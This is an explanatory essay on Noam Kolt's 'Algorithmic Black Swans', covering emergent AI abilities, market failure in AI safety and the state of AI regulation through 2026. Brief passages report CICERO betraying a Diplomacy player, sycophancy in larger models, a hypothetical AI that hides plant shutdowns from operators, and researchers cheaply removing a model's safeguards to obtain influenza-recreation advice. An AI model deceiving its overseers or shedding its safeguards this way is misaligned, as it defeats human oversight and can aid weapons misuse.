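# Algorithmic black swans: Noam Kolt's case for regulating rare catastrophic harms from AI

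## What an algorithmic black swan is

An algorithmic black swan is a large, hard-to-predict harm to society that arises from the wide use of unsafe artificial intelligence. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar now at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out the idea in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, which the *Washington University Law Review* published in 2024. He posted a preprint on 1 March 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and revised it that October, so the article analyses AI models and legal proposals as they stood in 2023.

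Kolt argues that companies have little reason to prevent harms that fall on society at large, while the American and European proposals of 2023 dealt mostly with immediate harms to individuals. The paper therefore calls on regulators to prepare for rare catastrophes from AI much as they prepare for pandemics and financial crises, and offers five principles for doing so.

### The definition and its neighbours

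The metaphor comes from Nassim Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan*. Europeans had assumed that all swans were white until they came across black ones in Australia. Taleb defines a black swan as an event that meets three conditions. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And people explain it after the fact, which makes it seem predictable.

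Kolt keeps Taleb's condition that a black swan has a large impact but loosens the condition that it comes as a surprise. In the article's paraphrase, black swans are highly consequential risks that are difficult to predict beforehand and easy to explain in hindsight. "Difficult to predict" is a much weaker condition than Taleb's. For example, the date of California's next big earthquake is difficult to predict, but nobody there would find an earthquake inconceivable. An algorithmic black swan is then any large societal risk that comes from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. Kolt's examples include farming systems that cause large-scale crop failures, drug-discovery software that someone uses to design chemical weapons, and an attack on AI that controls aviation infrastructure. The harm in such cases comes from the way software, organisations, incentives and regulation interact, so no single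 machine is the whole cause.

Several related terms are often confused. Barth and Schreft (2025), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, distinguish most of them by what people knew before the event. A tail risk lies at the far end of a probability distribution that people can estimate. For example, a 100-year storm has a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any given year and about a 26 per cent chance over thirty years, so an insurer can price it. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can name the event but cannot give it a reliable probability. An unknown unknown is an event nobody has conceived of, so nobody has considered its probability.

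Existential risk is defined by its severity, as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An algorithmic black swan can be far less severe. People have also already thought of existential risk from AI, and they often argue about it in public.

| Term | What people know beforehand | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail risk | The event and its rough probability | Very costly | A 100-year storm |
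| Knightian uncertainty | The event, without a reliable probability | Any | A new kind of bank run |
| Unknown unknown | Nothing; the event is outside their models | Any | The first pandemic in history |
| Existential risk | Anything from much to nothing | Extinction or permanent ruin | A war that ends humanity |

Barth and Schreft reserve the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns with very large effects. They argue that a black swan cannot be a tail event, because calling an event rare before it happens requires a roughly correct model of cause and effect, and a black swan shows that the model was wrong. They call a large event that people can name but not quantify a "grey swan", and a large, infrequent but well-understood event a "white swan".

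Kolt uses the term less strictly. The article's abstract equates black swans with "catastrophic tail events", its first part places many large AI risks among the unknown unknowns, and its last part treats them as cases of Knightian uncertainty. These descriptions cannot all be true of one harm. Most of the article's examples look like grey swans, because Kolt can describe them fairly well but nobody can reliably estimate their probability.

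### Three test cases

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered the same afternoon, in what traders named the Flash Crash. Kolt describes it as a trillion-dollar crash triggered by automated trading systems. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) includes trading systems that overreact to market anomalies among its examples of black swans. The Flash Crash surprised people and was explained afterwards, but it is doubtful that its impact was extreme, since prices came back. Barth and Schreft class even the stock market crash of October 1987, a much larger and longer-lasting fall, as a grey swan. Kolt groups the Flash Crash with well-documented harms such as racial bias in tools that predict reoffending, and contrasts these with larger threats to infrastructure and democratic institutions. It is probably best to treat the crash as a small-scale illustration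 of an algorithmic black swan, in which programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow and produced a result nobody had chosen.

COVID-19 undoubtedly had the impact of a black swan. Kolt lists it as one, alongside the 2008 recession and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but notes in a footnote that Taleb rejects the label. Taleb considers it a white swan because a global pandemic was bound to happen eventually. Other commentators call it a grey swan. Barth and Schreft grant that experts had long warned of a pandemic, but still call it a black swan because it overturned beliefs about how quickly a disease could spread worldwide and how interdependent supply chains are.

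This disagreement is mostly about how the event is described. A pandemic was foreseeable, but most people did not expect one that would halt international travel and empty offices for months. Almost any event becomes a surprise if it is described in enough detail, so a definition based on surprise needs to specify a level of detail, and Kolt's does not. Barth and Schreft avoid this problem with a checklist for use after the event. It covers how far governments intervened, how long the news coverage lasted, whether states created new joint bodies, whether industries reorganised, and whether legislatures passed far-reaching laws. The checklist may help a historian, but it is no use to a regulator who wants to know which AI harms to prepare for. It also measures the size of the reaction at least as much as the surprise.

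Recommendation algorithms fit the definition least well. Kolt takes the mechanism from Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. A system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing people's tastes than by serving them, because it is easier to choose what to show users with predictable tastes, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The effect on each person may be tiny, but if such a system radicalised only 0.1 per cent of two billion users, that would still be two million people. Kolt counts this among the algorithmic black swans and classifies it as "systemic risk", which in the article means the gradual erosion of social and political institutions. The EU AI Act uses the same phrase for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

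Yet Kolt also writes that we have known for over a decade that AI systems can manipulate people's preferences, so such manipulation is not a surprise. The size of the impact is also disputed. The article cites research and reporting that tie social media to divisive content, violence in Myanmar and changes in voting behaviour, but it also cites coverage of 2023 studies that found a less significant political effect.

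### Harms that are gradual or already forecast

A slow harm can still end in a sudden event. Barth and Schreft write of a "cliff", the point past which a damaged system no longer functions, and note that nobody may know where it is. For example, trust in elections could decline for twenty years without much visible consequence, until the losing side refuses to accept a close result. That refusal might count as a black swan even though polls had shown the decline. If there is no cliff and institutions work a little worse each year, the term does not fit, because nothing happens that could surprise anyone.

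Taleb holds that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for many people, but not for those who planned them. On this view, a harm that AI researchers already forecast and discuss every week can still be a black swan for a legislature that has never heard of it, or for a regulator who lacks the developer's test results.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion formally. They define a kind of black swan that can occur in a world whose rules never change. It is an outcome that people treat as impossible, although it has a small real probability, and whose payoff they overestimate. Their example is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008. They argue that only investors' perception of the firm changed over those three days. If Lee and colleagues are right, a harm that was forecast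 can still be a black swan, because decision-makers who disregard a warning are as exposed as if they had received none.

A strict definition of a black swan, which excludes anything gradual or already forecast, would leave little of Kolt's list, since a harm that somebody can describe in a law review is no longer inconceivable. Most of the argument would still hold. It depends on harms that are very large, that can't be given reliable probabilities, and that fall mainly on people other than those who cause them. A grey swan, which is rare but foreseeable, can meet all three conditions.

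The choice of label affects the remedy. Barth and Schreft point out that policymakers who picture a tail event will put their effort into prediction and risk management, whereas an unknowable event calls for resilience, the ability to take a shock without losing viability. Forecasting can help with the misuse of drug-discovery software, because people know roughly what to look for, but not with a harm that nobody has imagined. Slow polarisation calls for steady measurement over many years, because a regulator who waits for a dramatic event will miss it. Kolt puts all of these harms under one name, which makes them look more alike than they are.

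### Do new abilities arrive without warning?

Kolt gives two technical reasons to expect such harms. One is that AI models acquire abilities that their makers did not foresee. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, it could write computer code and complete college-level exams, and Kolt attributes the difference from earlier models to sheer scale. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called skills that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones "emergent abilities". In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues had reported that when they kept training a model on small logic and arithmetic problems, its accuracy rose to nearly perfect after a long stretch of failure. Kolt compares such jumps to water freezing.

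An AI system can also have abilities that no one has tested for. The article's example is CICERO, an agent Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. CICERO agreed with another player not to attack a territory, then betrayed that player.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Kolt cites their paper in a footnote without discussing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the mechanism in its simplest form. A model's underlying score *z* rises smoothly with its scale *s*, so that *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, but the test records a pass only when *z* exceeds a threshold τ. The test result therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, even though *z* itself does not jump.

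All-or-nothing marking of a long answer has a similar effect. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and errors in the digits are independent, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per digit it will succeed about one time in three, and at 99 per cent about nine times in ten. On a chart of whole answers, this improvement looks like a leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted earlier results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed that some genuine jumps might exist.

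Other researchers challenge the claim differently. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), they attribute the supposedly new abilities to a predictable improvement in learning from examples in the prompt, together with extra training in following instructions.

The replies since then have been fairly strong. Du and colleagues, whom *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes at length, found that abilities appear once pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains when performance is measured with continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that the choice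 of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations. Researchers still don't know which visible jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

The pure artefact theory therefore looks too strong. But some of the best evidence against it comes from small models, or from one model during training, and Kolt's worry is about the next, larger model. The comparison with freezing water also blurs the difference between sudden and unpredictable change. A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature, and a smooth improvement can surprise everyone if nobody is measuring it.

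Regulation depends on whether anyone can predict what the next model will be able to do. A smooth curve helps only if researchers know where on it a given ability begins, such as the ability to write working attack code, and finding that point for an old ability does not reveal it for a new one. Many harms are also pass-or-fail, since an attacker either gets into the water plant or does not. The measurement objection therefore makes Kolt's account somewhat less dramatic but leaves the forecasting problem largely in place. It also gives some reason to hope that better measurement could make a few black swans foreseeable.

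### Does greater capability bring safety?

The other ground is that more capable systems are not automatically safer. Kolt's evidence dates from 2021 to 2023. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked language models questions that invite common human falsehoods, and the larger models answered less truthfully than the smaller ones. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinion back to them, which they called sycophancy, and also expressed stronger views on gun rights and immigration. Mark Chen and colleagues evaluated OpenAI's code-writing model Codex and found that it was more likely to produce faulty code when the code it was given already had faults.

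The mechanism is clearest in the Codex result. The model had learned to continue text, and the most fitting continuation of bad code is more bad code. The alignment problem has two parts, choosing the right goal for a system and making sure the system pursues it. Kolt imagines an AI told to reduce energy use in water treatment plants. It might cut off their power, in which case the designers chose the goal badly. Or it might learn to shut plants down only when no operator is likely to notice. A more capable system is better at finding such shortcuts, which can make a badly chosen goal more dangerous.

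These findings show that a model's capabilities can improve without an equal improvement in safety. Kolt goes further and writes that equal improvements in safety "rarely" happen, but a handful of striking examples cannot establish how often something happens, particularly when one of them uses questions that lead a model into error. The models are also several generations old. Developers can train against a known fault, so results from 2021 to 2023 do not show whether a model from 2026 flatters its users more or less than its predecessor did. The findings do justify testing for safety separately instead of inferring it from a high score on something else.

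Lee and colleagues argue more generally that machine learning systems stay vulnerable to black swans however large they become. In their mathematical model, an agent learns about the world through people's distorted sense of what is likely and what is valuable. With more experience, its estimates converge on that distorted picture. The gap between the picture and the real world has a minimum size, which depends on how badly people misjudge rewards and how many outcomes they wrongly treat as impossible. This theorem is about a simplified decision problem, and it applies to real systems only to the extent that they inherit human misjudgements in this way.

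Kolt's point about misuse has held up best. A system that explains physics and philosophy better can also write more convincing misinformation. The ability itself is the hazard, and a better model increases it unless something else restrains the model's use. None of this becomes catastrophic until people rely on such systems where failure would do great harm. Kolt separately observes that users were already increasingly willing to deploy AI in high-stakes settings.

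## The claim that markets and lawmakers neglect these harms

Kolt's case for new regulation joins an economic argument to a legal one:

1. Competition rewards AI developers for speed more than for safety.
2. Developers do not bear the full cost of the harm their products cause.
3. The laws that the United States and the European Union had proposed by 2023 did not correct this.
4. Governments therefore need new regulation aimed at large harms to society.

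The claims about competition and cost describe a market failure, in which firms pursuing their own interests produce a bad result for society. The claim about law describes the law in 2023, much of which has since changed.

### Why competition favours speed

Kolt begins with the culture of AI research, in which developers often treat safety as an extra. Civil engineers do not talk about building "safe bridges", because safety is part of what building a bridge means. By one count from 2022, only about 2 per cent of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety. From 2020 the conference asked authors to describe how their work might affect society. Toby Shevlane, who interviewed leading researchers for a doctoral thesis, concluded that the requirement changed what people wrote in their papers but did not filter out harmful papers.

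The argument rests mainly on commercial pressure. A developer that releases a product first gains customers and prestige, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Meta rushed to catch up. Safety work uses money and staff that could go elsewhere, and a safeguard can make a product less useful. If cautious firms keep losing ground, the firms most willing to take risks will end up ahead. Every developer might prefer a slower race, but one that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals.

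The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Nobody knows what share of papers should be about safety, and conference papers are a poor measure of what companies spend on it. Competition can improve safety when buyers can see a danger and would suffer from it themselves. A bank, for example, will not knowingly buy a chatbot that leaks its customers' account details. The bias against safety is probably worst where the buyer cannot detect the danger or someone else suffers the harm.

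### Who pays for flawed code

Kolt's main example is a tool that writes computer code, such as GitHub Copilot. Suppose a programmer accepts a suggestion that contains a security flaw, and the programmer's employer sells the finished software. An attacker then uses the flaw to steal from the software's users. The employer suffers because its product is worse than it thought, but the users suffer most, although they never used the code-writing tool and may not know it exists. Their loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, and Kolt compares it to carbon emissions.

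If an AI coding tool introduced a flaw into widely used software, the software's users would struggle to sue the toolmaker. The harm would reach them indirectly, and the toolmaker could reply that the programmers should have checked the code. Each user may also have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, even if the total losses are enormous, and thousands of strangers find it hard to organise. Even if they won, the damage could exceed what any single company or insurer can pay. A single flaw can affect millions of people. In 2017, a human-written vulnerability in a common software framework led to a breach that exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers.

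To see how these obstacles combine, suppose a flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $500 million. If the damage occurs, the toolmaker has a 10 per cent chance of being held liable, and it has only $5 billion to pay with. Its expected loss is then 0.01 × 0.1 × $5 billion, or $5 million. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend up to $5 million on prevention, when up to $500 million would be worth spending. Once the damage exceeds what the toolmaker owns, further damage costs it nothing, so the gap widens as the harm grows.

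The programmer's employer could in principle close some of this gap by demanding safer tools, since its customers may sue it. Kolt doubts that this works well, because programmers often cannot judge how secure the generated code is and so will not pay more for a safer tool. Toolmakers may also not know how to build one, and better incentives would solve that technical problem only by leading companies to fund research.

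Lawmakers could address much of the problem in the example through ordinary liability rules, such as making it easier to prove who caused the harm or letting users combine their small claims. These rules do not help when the damage is more than anyone can pay. This part of the argument applies specifically to catastrophes, and it is the strongest reason to act before the harm occurs.

### Voluntary safety measures

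Developers invest in safety without being legally required to. Kolt acknowledges that the leading companies employed safety teams, that some tightly controlled access to their models, and that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint guidance in 2022 on releasing language models. He objects that these measures mostly addressed the immediate risks of existing products.

The American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin are more pessimistic in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They cite Kolt on the value of being first, and argue that companies are unlikely to benefit enough from voluntary guidelines to make following them worthwhile. They also say that self-regulation in other industries has tended to work better alongside mandatory rules than in place of them.

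One test of this view came in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next Claude model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

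In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic accepted a real competitive disadvantage by pausing pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves no room for caution.

However, the effect on the pace of AI may be tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the effect is small because other research and development continues during the pause, but thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI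 research. The group expects that continuing this practice as AI took over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed as law, would delay it by about two months.

These figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they measure time rather than safety. Six weeks of security work could be very valuable if it stops a theft, even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. But the figures suggest that one company can do little to change the overall pace while all the others continue.

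Amodei's essay also asked for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Companies racing each other have good reason to want rules that also slow their rivals. They may also prefer rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. Kolt cites a report that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act in 2023. Competition probably reduces what a developer will pay for safety, but not to zero.

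### The proposals of 2023

Kolt analysed the draft AI Act that EU member states agreed on in the Council in late 2022, which differs considerably from the Act that the EU adopted in 2024. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and required checks, records and human oversight for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to sue.

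American policy was mostly voluntary. Companies did not have to follow the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s AI Risk Management Framework. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required some companies to assess the effects of their automated decisions, but it did not cover banks, airlines or public agencies. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for general-purpose AI but did not introduce a bill to create them.

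Kolt's general criticism is that the EU draft treated AI as a matter of product safety. Product safety law involves checking whether a product will hurt the person who uses it, which is a poor way to find harms that spread across a whole society. Kolt identifies three gaps.

### General-purpose AI

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on it, so a defect in the model can affect all those products. Kolt found that American proposals barely mentioned such models and that the Council's draft was too lenient on them, exempting them from the duty to report serious incidents. Under the draft, responsibility could pass from a large developer to a small company that made a "substantial modification", a phrase the draft defined poorly. A developer could also avoid the high-risk rules by stating in its instructions that customers must not use the system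 for high-risk purposes.

The adopted Act closes most of this gap. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Stricter duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others, partly based on how many people use them. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

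The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still obey the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

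Lawmakers therefore no longer ignore general-purpose AI, but SB 53 is a fairly weak answer to the market failure. It lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the companies it covers.

### Proliferation and misuse

People can copy software far more easily than they can copy a reactor or a virus. Kolt gives the example of a drug-discovery program that generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers repurposed it. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. Researchers removed the model's safeguards for about $200, and it then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues concede that getting instructions is not the hardest part of making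 a biological weapon.

Kolt points out that the United States has strict rules for aircraft, dangerous pathogens and nuclear material, but he found nothing comparable for AI. The Council's draft mentioned misuse in only two of its operative provisions. It also exempted systems developed solely for scientific research, although the drug-discovery program shows that research software can be dangerous.

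By late 2026 the law dealt with misuse more directly. The Code of Practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks among the risks its signatories must assess. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect their model weights and how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with such weapons.

But the EU's AI Act, as adopted, still exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. Kolt's best-known example, a specialised program for designing molecules, would probably also escape the EU and California rules for the most capable models, because it needs far less computing power than their thresholds. No regulator can recall a model once its developer has published the weights and thousands of people have downloaded them.

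### Slow damage to institutions

Kolt found little protection against systemic risk, by which he means slow damage to institutions. The White House blueprint addressed the reader as "you" throughout and promised protection to individuals. NIST's framework mentioned effects on society without explaining how to deal with them. The Council's draft banned some manipulative systems, but only if they were likely to harm a person physically or psychologically, so the ban might not cover subtle political manipulation of millions of people.

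This gap was smaller in 2023 than Kolt suggests, at least in Europe. The EU had already adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce risks to society from their algorithms. Kolt mentions it only in a footnote and doubts how far it would reach AI developers. But the act applies directly to the recommendation algorithms he uses as his main example of slow political harm.

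The adopted AI Act goes somewhat further than the draft. Its ban on manipulation covers significant harm to groups as well as individuals, and the Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must consider. California's law does little to address a gradual harm such as a twenty-year decline in trust, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both laws also rely on foreseeability, so neither is designed for a harm that nobody has imagined.

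### Federal action and abandoned proposals

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute in early December 2026. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", describes the result as licensing in practice. A company can hardly treat a request as optional if it might lose the right to sell its product by refusing.

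Three major federal proposals were pending, according to *Transformer*'s December 2026 article "The strongest AI bills yet". All would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This bill comes closest to addressing Kolt's point about who pays, although a court might not treat a flawed line of code as an action by the model.

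Two of the legislative proposals discussed in Kolt's article never became law. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, and did so later that year. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a breach of certain AI Act duties had caused the harm. It would have done little for the victims of flawed code, because the AI Act does not generally class code-writing tools as high-risk. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which defined harm as harm to individuals, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

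| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | Applied since August 2025 | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Binding from that date |
| NIST framework | Available to companies | Voluntary |
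| US pre-release framework | Ordered June 2026 | Voluntary on paper |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Before Congress or in draft | Proposals |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | None |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | None |

Kolt's description of the law was largely fair for 2023, but it would now be wrong about general-purpose AI and only partly right about misuse. The economic argument holds up better. Developers still do not pay for most of the harm they might cause, so companies left to themselves will probably do too little to prevent it. The case for new regulation also requires that regulators can do better, and their slowness is one reason to doubt this. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to greet another tree. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April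 2021 but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later.

### Present and future harms

Some critics think lawmakers should give speculative catastrophes less attention. AI already discriminates against job applicants and helps criminals commit fraud. Lawmakers have limited time, so each hearing about a possible disaster may replace one about people AI is hurting now. The journal *Nature* made a version of this argument in a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

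Kolt answers that protections for individuals are necessary but insufficient, and that policymakers also owe the public protection from large-scale harms. Kolt argues that far more resources already go to well-documented harms, such as biased algorithms, than to threats against infrastructure or democracy. This explains why large harms deserve more attention than they got in 2023, but it does not show that they could get it without taking attention or resources away from other problems.

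Arbel and colleagues call the dispute a "false choice". They favour what they call systemic regulation, meaning rules for AI as a technology, from research and design onwards, as well as rules for particular uses. A government that screens models before release could check for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Laws against present harms would give legislators something to amend when new dangers appear, and lawsuits could expose a faulty system before it causes wider damage. Fear of catastrophe might also win support for regulation from people who have never worried much about privacy.

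The practical half of this argument is convincing, because the same test or incident report can often serve both purposes. The political half is less certain. Arbel and colleagues rely on an analogy with climate change, and cite a study in which people who noticed its immediate effects were more likely to change their minds about global warming. That is evidence about public opinion, and it doesn't show that legislatures, which have many competing demands on their time, would respond the same way. Arbel and colleagues also accept that some politics around AI is lopsided. Their example is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who they say warned of catastrophe while lobbying against many forms of regulation in the short term.

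Both sides can cite events since then. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's duties for the most capable models were already in force, so the rules on large-scale risk took effect before many of the rules on everyday harm. But the Commission had justified the delay mainly by citing late technical standards and the burden on business, not by ranking catastrophe above discrimination. California addressed both kinds of harm in autumn 2025, when it enacted SB 53 and, two weeks later, a law to protect people, especially children, who use companion chatbots.

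## Four principles for designing regulation and their reception among legal scholars

Kolt calls his five principles a roadmap and leaves the detailed rules to policymakers. The fifth concerns how much weight to give worst-case outcomes. The other four concern how regulators should work, and each completes the phrase "AI governance should":

1. Anticipation: "aim to anticipate and mitigate large-scale societal harm from AI systems".
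2. Diversification: "adopt a portfolio approach comprised of diverse and uncorrelated regulatory strategies".
3. Scalability: "be highly scalable".
4. Experimentation: "continually explore and evaluate new regulatory strategies".

### Anticipation

Kolt gives three reasons for acting before a harm occurs. Prevention can be much cheaper than repair, it leaves lawmakers free to choose a different policy later, and some harms are irreversible. He imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation infrastructure to carry out an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, or worse. The attack sets off an international conflict. No payment could make up for the losses, so a lawsuit afterwards would achieve little.

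To prevent a harm, regulators have to know about it early, and usually they don't. David Collingridge described this problem, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee what it will do to society. Once they can see its effects, so much of the economy depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

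Kolt thought the EU's draft AI Act would run into the dilemma, because its procedure for updating the list of high-risk uses was cumbersome. The adopted Act also lets the European Commission amend the list. But Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to do so. They see some advantage in this vagueness, since no rule can list every contingency in advance.

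To address the dilemma, Kolt proposes helping regulators learn faster from three sources of information. Governments could measure the abilities of leading AI systems, using their own staff or contractors. The law could require developers to audit their systems and report the results. It could also protect and pay whistleblowers, such as engineers who know of a danger that their employer has kept quiet. These sources complement one another. Government testers find only what they think to test for. Developers know more but have reasons to withhold information, and employees can expose what a company hides, but only if they see it.

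*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how reporting by developers might work. Governments would receive the most information, including details of upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive information only about risks, harms and safeguards. A developer that contributed no reports would get none from its competitors. Developers might also pay a deposit, which they would recover gradually as long as they reported in good faith.

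The reports would include near misses, which matter particularly for rare catastrophes because regulators have so few catastrophes to learn from. The AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only harms that deployed systems had already caused.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a company may test its models less rigorously if it has to disclose the results. They suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from their reports. A safe harbour that stopped victims from using a report as evidence would be a modest concession, but one that excused the developer from paying for the harm itself would worsen the market failure that Kolt's article describes.

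Better information helps less against a harm that nobody has imagined, since all three sources depend on somebody looking for a danger or noticing it. Kolt cites scholars who would put more effort into limiting damage. Bryan Choi, for example, argues that because software errors are inevitable, liability law should shift from prevention to mitigation. In the aviation example, manual controls that work without the AI would help regardless of which flaw the attackers found. Collingridge similarly recommended decisions that people can reverse, because they cannot rely on forecasts. Kolt's principle includes the word "mitigate", but the tools he lists under it are mostly ways of learning about dangers.

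### Diversification

An investor who spreads money across many assets is less exposed to the failure of any one of them. Kolt applies this idea to regulation, along with the nuclear industry's practice of "defence in depth", which uses several independent layers of protection.

Kolt would place safeguards throughout the AI supply chain. Chip makers and cloud companies could vet their customers. Taxes or subsidies could push developers to spend more on safety. Developers could also limit how people use, modify and copy their most capable systems instead of releasing them in full. Kolt was especially concerned about research and development. Three developers had published joint guidance in 2022 on releasing language models, but he knew of no public agreement on safety during their development.

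The benefit of using several safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if 5 per cent of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, about one attack in twenty succeeds, fifty times as many, even if each safeguard still misses only 10 per cent overall.

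AI systems are likely to share weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues (2025) warn that safety failures may be correlated across the many products built on the same model, and that one method of attack can work on different models with similar designs. They also cite research in which models that produced insecure code tended to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

Legal safeguards can fail together too, and spreading work among agencies does little good if revoking one document can end it all. The tasks that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave to various government agencies all depended on that order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

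Completely independent safeguards are unrealistic, but regulators can choose safeguards that fail for different reasons. A mechanical limit on a water valve will still work after an attacker has fooled the software, but a second software filter built on the same model may not.

Kolt would also diversify the regulators. He quotes the economist Jón Daníelsson, who argues that a single financial regulator comes to prefer uniformity and to share the goals of established firms. Kolt finds a compelling alternative in the "regulatory markets" proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their proposal, the government sets the goals and private organisations compete to achieve them. In Kolt's version, private auditing firms compete for AI companies' business, which gives the auditors a reason to develop better safety audits.

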